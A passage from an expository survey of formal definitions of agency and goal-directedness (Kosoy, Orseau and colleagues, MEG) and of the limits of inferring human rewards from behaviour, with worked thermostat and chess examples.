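where π is drawn at random from ξ. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10 bits. With K(U) for the complexity of the utility function, the system's degree of agency is g(G|U) − K(U). Subtracting K(U) stops us from calling a table an excellent agent because it is so good at being exactly that table.

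The baseline needs to favour simple policies. Otherwise, a heater that is always on could score highly with the utility function "be on at every step". If the baseline treats all sequences of 1,000 on-off choices as equally likely, g is 1,000 bits, while the utility function might take only 10, giving the heater a score of 990. Under a simplicity prior, "always on" might have a weight of 1/8, so g would be 3 bits and the score would be 3 − 10 = −7. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), which defines g for programs embedded in a physical world, accordingly recommends simplicity priors for both the baseline and the hypotheses about the world.

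If the environment is known, changing the universal machine multiplies the weights in ξ by at most a constant factor and changes K(U) by at most a constant, so the score g − K(U) changes by a bounded amount. Its sign can still change, which is a particular concern because positive scores are also bounded by a constant. The program "work out the best policy for U" has length K(U) + c, where c is the length of a planner for that environment. The policy it computes does at least as well as G, so the baseline gives probability at least about 2^-(K(U)+c) to doing as well as G. Hence g − K(U) is at most about c, and a positive score is limited by the constant just as in the comparison of agents with devices.

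If the beliefs about the environment also come from a simplicity prior, changing the machine can change which policies do as well as G. For example, a dogmatic prior that assigns high probability to hell after any deviation from "always on" would make "always on" look like a rare achievement.

Kosoy has given two answers to the problem of the constant. One is to count computing time and memory as well as program length. A short program that plans by checking every possibility then no longer counts as simple, and a system can score well by doing hard work efficiently. But we must then choose how to weight each resource, as well as which machine to use.

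The other way to avoid dependence on the machine is to ask only whether the measure is infinite. In an earlier version of the measure, a policy has goal-directed intelligence g if every policy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the utility function and the agent's beliefs together. Solomonoff's prior is not computable, so no planner program can work out the best policy for an agent with that prior, and g can be infinite. Kosoy observes that g differs between machines by at most a constant, so whether it is infinite does not depend on the machine. Martin-Löf randomness is robust in the same way. But a computable policy cannot have infinite g, because it matches its own performance and has a finite program. The robust definition therefore applies only to idealized agents, not to thermostats, animals or computers. Kosoy and Appel's version for physical programs does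 not cover those idealized agents either, because it leaves g undefined for uncomputable agents and never allows it to be infinite.

### A thermostat on two machines

We can now put numbers on Dennett's borderline case, a thermostat set to 20 °C that turns the heater on at every cold reading and off at every warm one. On universal machine A, its shortest description as a device takes 12 bits, and the shortest description of its goal, a room close to 20 °C, takes 10. On machine B, which has a short code for if-then rules, the device takes 8 bits and the goal 11. These lengths are invented, but they differ between the machines by only a few bits, much less than one should expect between two real programming languages. We ignore all longer descriptions and assume that no other simple policy keeps the room as close to 20 °C.

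On machine A, the agent description has weight 2^-10 and the device description has weight 2^-12. Both descriptions predict every output correctly, so P(agent) is 4/5. On machine B, the weights are 2^-11 and 2^-8, so P(agent) is 1/9.

For Kosoy's measure, only the thermostat's own policy does as well as the thermostat. On A, the baseline gives that policy weight 2^-12, so g = 12 and the score is 12 − 10 = 2. On B, g = 8 and the score is 8 − 11 = −3.

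To measure a heater's optimization power, suppose that without it the room would be equally likely to end the hour at any of 32 whole-number temperatures. With the heater, the room ends at 20 °C, the best of the 32, so the optimization power is log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

| Measure | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being an agent (Orseau and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| g − K(U) (Kosoy) | +2 | −3 |
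| Optimization power (Yudkowsky) | 5 bits | 5 bits |

The thermostat is probably an agent on machine A but probably a device on machine B. More observation won't settle the matter, because the two descriptions make identical predictions and the odds between them are the same after a million readings as after ten. Orseau and colleagues write that the bias in the prior vanishes quickly with evidence, which is true of predictions, since observers with either machine soon predict the thermostat perfectly. Doubling the penalty on goals, as Orseau and colleagues suggest for the speed prior, would by itself reduce the probability that the thermostat is an agent on A from 0.80 to about 0.004.

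Only the optimization power stays the same, and it depends on the weather instead. In a mild climate where an unheated room ends at 20 °C a quarter of the time, it is 2 bits. A figure of 5 bits doesn't mean that the thermostat is an agent, because a stone that reliably rolls to the lowest of 32 ledges gets the same figure when measured against a preference for low places.

### A measure that needs no universal machine

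Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, does away with program length. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea, like Orseau and colleagues, but they ask only how well a given utility function predicts a system's decisions. For each level of success that an agent could have, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these policies, minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly:

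MEG_U(π) = max E_π [Σ (log π_maxent(D) − log 1/|D|)],

where the sum runs over the decisions D and |D| is the number of options at each.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%. With natural logarithms, the average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

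MEG has properties that the measures based on program length lack. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG, that MEG lies between zero for a random policy and a known maximum, and that it is zero for anything the system cannot influence. They also computed it for policies in a small grid with a cliff, where it fell as the policies became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

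Any such measure has to deal with the utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions, but they instead restrict the variables that the utility function can refer to. If these variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. So we measure a thermostat's goal-directedness towards the temperature of the room, not the position of its switch.

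MEG depends on the choice of variables, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine. If half the readings are cold and the heater is recorded as either on or off, our thermostat has a MEG of 1 bit per decision. Suppose we instead record seven different ways of being off, which all have the same effect on the room, and the thermostat always uses the same one. At a cold reading it picks the only good option out of eight, which contributes 3 bits. At a warm reading the utility function only narrows the choice to the seven ways of being off, which contributes log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The average is now 1.6 bits per decision, although the thermostat and the room haven't changed.

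MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and they recommend reading it as a measure of the evidence those variables provide about goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that we did not measure the variables relevant to the system's goal. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

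Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to how MEG scores a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every path is equally good there, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering at random, and MEG is zero. They argue that because zero is also the highest possible value in this maze, all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. If MEG measures evidence, zero seems right, since nothing the mouse does could show whether it wants cheese.

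Their example of two mice racing for the same cheese is harder to answer. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. We cannot predict what a mouse with a given goal will do without a model of the other mouse, and the methods they review need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness can show only how well a formal model fits a system. Proponents of such measures have been working on the narrower problem of distinguishing a lack of motivation from a lack of ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best behaviour possible given those abilities.

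### Whether the definitions agree

Nobody appears to have proved that any two of these independently developed definitions pick out the same agents. The closest match is between Kosoy's g and Yudkowsky's optimization power, whose formulas are identical if we treat policies as the outcomes and the baseline ξ as the measure. But this is one definition applied to a new kind of object, so the match is less surprising than the equivalence of the definitions of randomness by tests, programs and bets.

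In the thermostat example, Kosoy's score also matches Orseau and colleagues' result. Odds of 4 to 1 on machine A are 2 bits in favour of an agent, and odds of 1 to 8 on machine B are 3 bits against. The two measures match whenever a system is perfectly reliable and no other policy in the baseline does as well, because both then reduce to the length of the policy minus the length of the goal.

The two definitions give different results for a lazier thermostat that heats only at every second cold reading. In twenty readings, ten of them cold, it makes five mistakes, which Orseau and colleagues' agent hypothesis treats as random errors. Even with the most favourable error rate, one in four, this hypothesis gives the twenty outputs a probability of about 2^-16, or 2^-26 after including the 10 bits for the goal. If a device that heats at every second cold reading takes 15 bits on machine A, the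 odds are about 2,000 to 1 that the thermostat is a device, and they increase with every reading. Kosoy's measure ignores the pattern of the mistakes and depends on how many simple policies keep the room at least as comfortable. The ordinary thermostat and the lazier one both do, so g is 11.8, and the score of 1.8 still favours an agent. Even on a single machine, then, the definitions differ on whether an agent must act as its goal dictates or achieve more than chance would.

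The appendix "Mathematical equivalences" in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) relates their method to that of Orseau and colleagues. It gives each utility function a weight, either the same for all or 2^-λℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is again the length on a reference machine and λ is a constant that must also be chosen. Xu and Rivera describe their own sampling of policies as a rough approximation to the older definition, which they find more elegant, so the appendix shows that the methods are similar rather than equivalent.

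Some proposals contradict each other. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) discusses a definition on which the complexity of an agent's whole trajectory must grow in proportion to time, so that nobody can compute what it will do. An agent that optimizes perfectly is predictable, and so fails this condition. The condition is better than its rivals in being O(1)-robust, since a bounded change in complexity cannot affect a rate of growth. However, a machine that tosses a fair coin and prints the results satisfies the condition as well as anything could, so it is hard to see it as a definition of agency.

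*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several proposals, motivated by the hope that optimization, like information, has one scale that works everywhere. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency has no such scale. To call a system an agent, they say, we have to decide where its boundary is, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be said to have that as its goal, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss the rock's goal, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

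Abel and colleagues' argument covers MEG as well as the measures based on program length, since their notion of a reference frame includes both a preference for short descriptions and a list of variables. They concede that the argument is philosophical, without a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof. The argument also doesn't settle how much reasonable frames disagree. AlphaGo's network would count as an agent on any machine that doesn't come with a very short program for either the network or a good planner, while a difference of a few bits can change whether the thermostat counts as one. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be chosen by their predictive power, which would be a return to Dennett's approach.

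In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still treated the mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem. One of its two suggested starting points was to write a goal as a probability distribution, as Wentworth did. Until there is a definition, it pointed to an AI system's time horizon, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which the system succeeds about half the time, which researchers can measure without defining a goal.

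## Inferring goals from behaviour, 2017–2026

Measures of agency are used to judge whether a system has a goal at all. If we already know that it has one, we may want to find out what it is, for instance so that we can help. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, aims to recover a reward function (a numerical score for actions or outcomes) from an agent's behaviour. Its methods usually assume that the agent acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer their goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to do this.

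A person's policy π gives their action in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains the person if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer gives the observer no new information.

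A chess player might try to win but often overlook knight forks. Most of us would explain the player's moves by pairing a reward for winning with a planner that looks for good moves but misses forks. We call this the intended pair. An assistant that knew the intended pair would point out the forks to the player.

Every reward function can explain every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, we can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward is, so a player's moves are compatible with wanting to win or wanting to lose. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that if an assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 to a person and the other −1, and the assistant can't tell which. Choosing wrongly gives the worst possible loss, 2, and tossing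 a coin gives an average loss of 1.

### Three explanations that cost almost nothing extra

Results of this kind usually lose their force once we prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. They found three "degenerate" pairs that explain any policy:

- The indifferent planner ignores the reward and always returns π. We can pair it with a reward of 0 for everything. On this account, the chess player wants nothing.
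- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. We pair it with R_π, which gives 1 to the action that π takes and 0 to every other action. The player wants to make exactly these moves, blunders included, and never makes a mistake.
- The minimizing planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. We pair it with −R_π. The player dislikes exactly these moves and always makes them.

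To prove that these pairs are simple, suppose there are finitely many situations, actions and reward values, so that policies, reward functions and planners are all finite tables. Let (p, R) be any pair that explains π. A short program can take a description of the pair and apply p to R, which gives π. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a,

where a is the length of the instructions for applying a planner to a reward function. Other short programs build the degenerate pairs from π. For the greedy pair, the program writes 1 next to the action that π takes in each situation and 0 next to the others, and adds the instruction to take the action with the highest number. If none of these programs is longer than b bits, each degenerate pair has complexity at most

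K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

This holds for every pair that explains π, including the simplest. So each degenerate pair is within a + b bits of the simplest explanation, however complicated the person is.

Every explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same complexity. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and describing the two reversals takes only a few bits. Describing a player as wanting to win but missing forks is therefore about as complex as describing one who wants to lose, plays as if they wanted to win, and misses forks.

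The proof works on every universal machine, but a and b depend on the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived machine could make the intended pair by far the simplest. They exclude such machines by requiring that converting any pair into a degenerate one, or into its opposite, adds at most c bits. The intended pair can then be at most c bits simpler than a degenerate pair. They leave it to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable.

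### Whether the intended pair is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative, because finding an acceptable formal definition of the intended pair would nearly solve the problem.

We can say exactly what the conjecture requires. Any pair that explains π determines π, so by a standard identity for prefix-free complexity,

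K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

up to a constant. Here π* is a shortest program for π, and the last term is the number of bits needed to describe the pair to a machine that already has π*. The conjecture is therefore that someone with the shortest program for a person's behaviour would still need a lot of information to find the intended pair.

One of their arguments is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify the size of every such effect. This makes it complex, but not necessarily more complex than the policy, which already determines what the person would pay after seeing any digits.

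The policy doesn't determine which of these effects are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann have a better argument here. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a puzzle about risky choices, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the intended pair depends on 200 independent yes-or-no judgments that the policy leaves open, describing it takes about 200 bits more than describing the policy. But if people disagree this much, many different pairs may be acceptable, and the simplest of them could have a much shorter description.

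The shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the intended pair. If a brain stores its goals separately from its methods of planning, the shortest program might do the same, and a few bits would be enough to mark the two parts. The proof does not rule this out. The intended pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but on a reasonable machine it could not be much simpler.

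Degenerate explanations are a problem for an assistant but not for a physicist who only wants predictions. Physics has them too. For example, we could explain the history of the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists every event. But if two explanations agree about every possible experiment, the physicist can use either. An assistant has to separate the reward from the planner and act on the reward alone, so it matters which planner and reward it has inferred.

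### A policy of 1,000 bits

Suppose that the chess player's policy takes 1,000 bits on each of two universal machines, A and B, and that no object's complexity differs by more than 100 bits between them. The lengths in the table are invented.

| Explanation | What the player wants | Bits on A | Bits on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | 1,020 | 1,045 |
| Greedy planner, R_π | To make exactly these moves | 1,030 | 1,025 |
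| Minimizing planner, −R_π | To avoid exactly these moves | 1,040 | 1,035 |
| Intended pair | To win | 1,300 | 1,250 |
| Opposite of the intended pair | To lose | 1,310 | 1,245 |

An observer using a simplicity prior based on machine A concludes that the player wants nothing, while one using B concludes that the player wants to make exactly these moves. If the only options are wanting to win and wanting to lose, the observer using A favours winning by 1,024 to 1, and the one using B favours losing by 32 to 1. More games would not change these odds, because all five pairs predict the same moves. The differences are smaller than the constant that separates the machines, so the observers cannot use simplicity to choose between the pairs, just as they could not use it to choose between two strings whose order changed with the machine.

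On A, the intended pair is 260 bits longer than the longest of the three degenerate pairs. Switching to a machine within 100 bits of A can lengthen one description by up to 100 bits and shorten another by up to 100, so it changes the difference between them by at most 200 bits. Simplicity therefore wrongly ranks all three degenerate pairs ahead of the intended one on every such machine, by at least 60 bits.

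If the intended pair took only 1,060 bits on A, its rank would again depend on the machine. Nobody knows which case applies to real people. If constants between ordinary programming languages are at least 10,000 bits, as Bauwens and colleagues' estimate suggests, the intended pair would need more than 20,000 extra bits for us to be sure that all these languages rank it behind the degenerate pairs. The claim that simplicity favours the wrong pair therefore rests on a conjecture that the gap is large, which isn't needed to claim that simplicity fails to single out the right pair.

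### Limiting the planner's resources

Counting running time as well as program length might not exclude the degenerate pairs, even if they look inefficient. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner runs π once for each available action to look up its reward, so with 32 legal moves it takes about 32 times as long. Leonid Levin's time-sensitive measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, which makes the penalty about 5 bits. Adding the running time itself would make the penalty larger. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a planner that can read the reward function's code could recognize R_π and run π just once.

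Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent planner has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

A more promising idea is to assume that people make the best use of limited time and attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two answers from an AI system without examining them fully. In this model, the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

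η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better the first answer really is, β measures attention, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose people choose the first answer 73% of the time, so that the log-odds are 1. The first answer may be better by 2, with β = 0.5 and no default. Or it may be worse by 2, with β = 0.5 and a default of 2 in its favour. Xing proves that, if attention and defaults can vary freely, any reward whatsoever fits the data, and that neither a Bayesian prior nor more comparisons of the same kind can settle the matter. If we assume that there are no defaults, the choices do show which answer is better, though not by how much. So the limit on attention does not identify the reward until we add an assumption about defaults.

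### Restricting the possible rewards

We could instead restrict the reward functions. If a reward may depend only on the situation, not on the action, R_π is generally not allowed, which rules out the greedy and minimizing pairs. The indifferent planner remains possible because it can be paired with any allowed reward, and describing the pair takes about K(π) + K(R) bits. If any allowed reward is simple, pairing it with the indifferent planner will be close to the simplest explanation, whatever the person does.

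If the class of possible goals contains only "win" and "draw", the observer can't conclude that the player wants to lose. But this restriction excludes losing as a goal without any evidence from the player's behaviour, and either remaining goal still fits every move when paired with a suitable planner. To learn which goal is right, we need to restrict the planner too.

### What behaviour reveals if we know the planner

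Researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after the action and β measures how reliably they choose well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave such a policy unchanged.

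For the change called potential shaping, choose a number Φ(s) for every situation s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is again the discount factor for delayed rewards. Along any path, the additions come to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = −Φ(s_0),

because everything else cancels. Every course of action from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the choice between them stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data removes this ambiguity. It adds that if rewards depend only on the situation, behaviour can determine them up to a constant, provided that actions affect the next situation in suitable ways.

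The other kind of change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action. If an action leads to each of two results with probability 1/2, a reward of 0 for both has the same average as a reward of a million for one and minus a million for the other, so the person behaves identically in both cases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these ambiguities are harmless while the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because the remaining rewards rank policies in the same order. The guarantee no longer holds if either changes. Suppose the probability of the first result in the example rises slightly, to 0.51. The action is then worth 0 under one reward and 20,000 under the other, though both fitted the earlier behaviour equally well.

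Data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that watching experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors. It also notes that some predictions about new circumstances are certain even when the reward is not. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also examines prediction, specifically which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour reveals about its model of the world.

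None of this overcomes Armstrong and Mindermann's result if the planner is unknown. We can build the degenerate planner-reward pairs from a policy that already covers every environment, so they fit all possible data from any number of environments.

### A slightly wrong planner

Any realistic model of human planning will contain errors, so it matters how much an error changes the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find that the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong value of β, since a wrong value only rescales the reward. But even a small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the outcomes the person is assumed to expect from actions, can make the inferred reward very wrong. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error.

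They also prove that, for any planner whose behaviour changes continuously with the reward, small errors in the behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. With β = 1, a person who values one option 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25% of the time, and a person who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

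*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more optimistic. It shows that, under certain conditions, improving the model of the person steadily improves the inferred reward, and its simulations of various biases support this. Skalse and Abate object that its main condition is hard to interpret, and that it measures the distance between rewards numerically, so 0.01 and −0.01 count as close even though they represent opposite preferences. The result is still useful where people have strong preferences, because a small error in the model is then less likely to reverse an inferred preference.

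### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

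The agent's internal workings are one source of further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win, based on the probabilities of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would differ. To use those steps as evidence, we would have to know what the variables in her reasoning stand for, and nobody has labelled them in a human brain.

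We can also learn the planner from tasks whose reward we know, which does rule out the degenerate pairs. If we pay the chess player to win and the player still misses forks, the greedy explanation gives a reward we know is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulated agents with five kinds of bias and found that learning the planner gave better results overall than assuming either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational one.

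In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using examples with known rewards. They prove that, with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given, and it works well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are poor. The guarantee requires behaviour to relate to rewards in the same way in training and in use. Experimenters know the reward in a robot task because they chose it. To apply the method to what people want from their lives, we would have to assume that people pursue those goals with the same planner they use in tasks where we know the reward. Their behaviour alone cannot confirm this, since the indifferent planner would fit it just as well.
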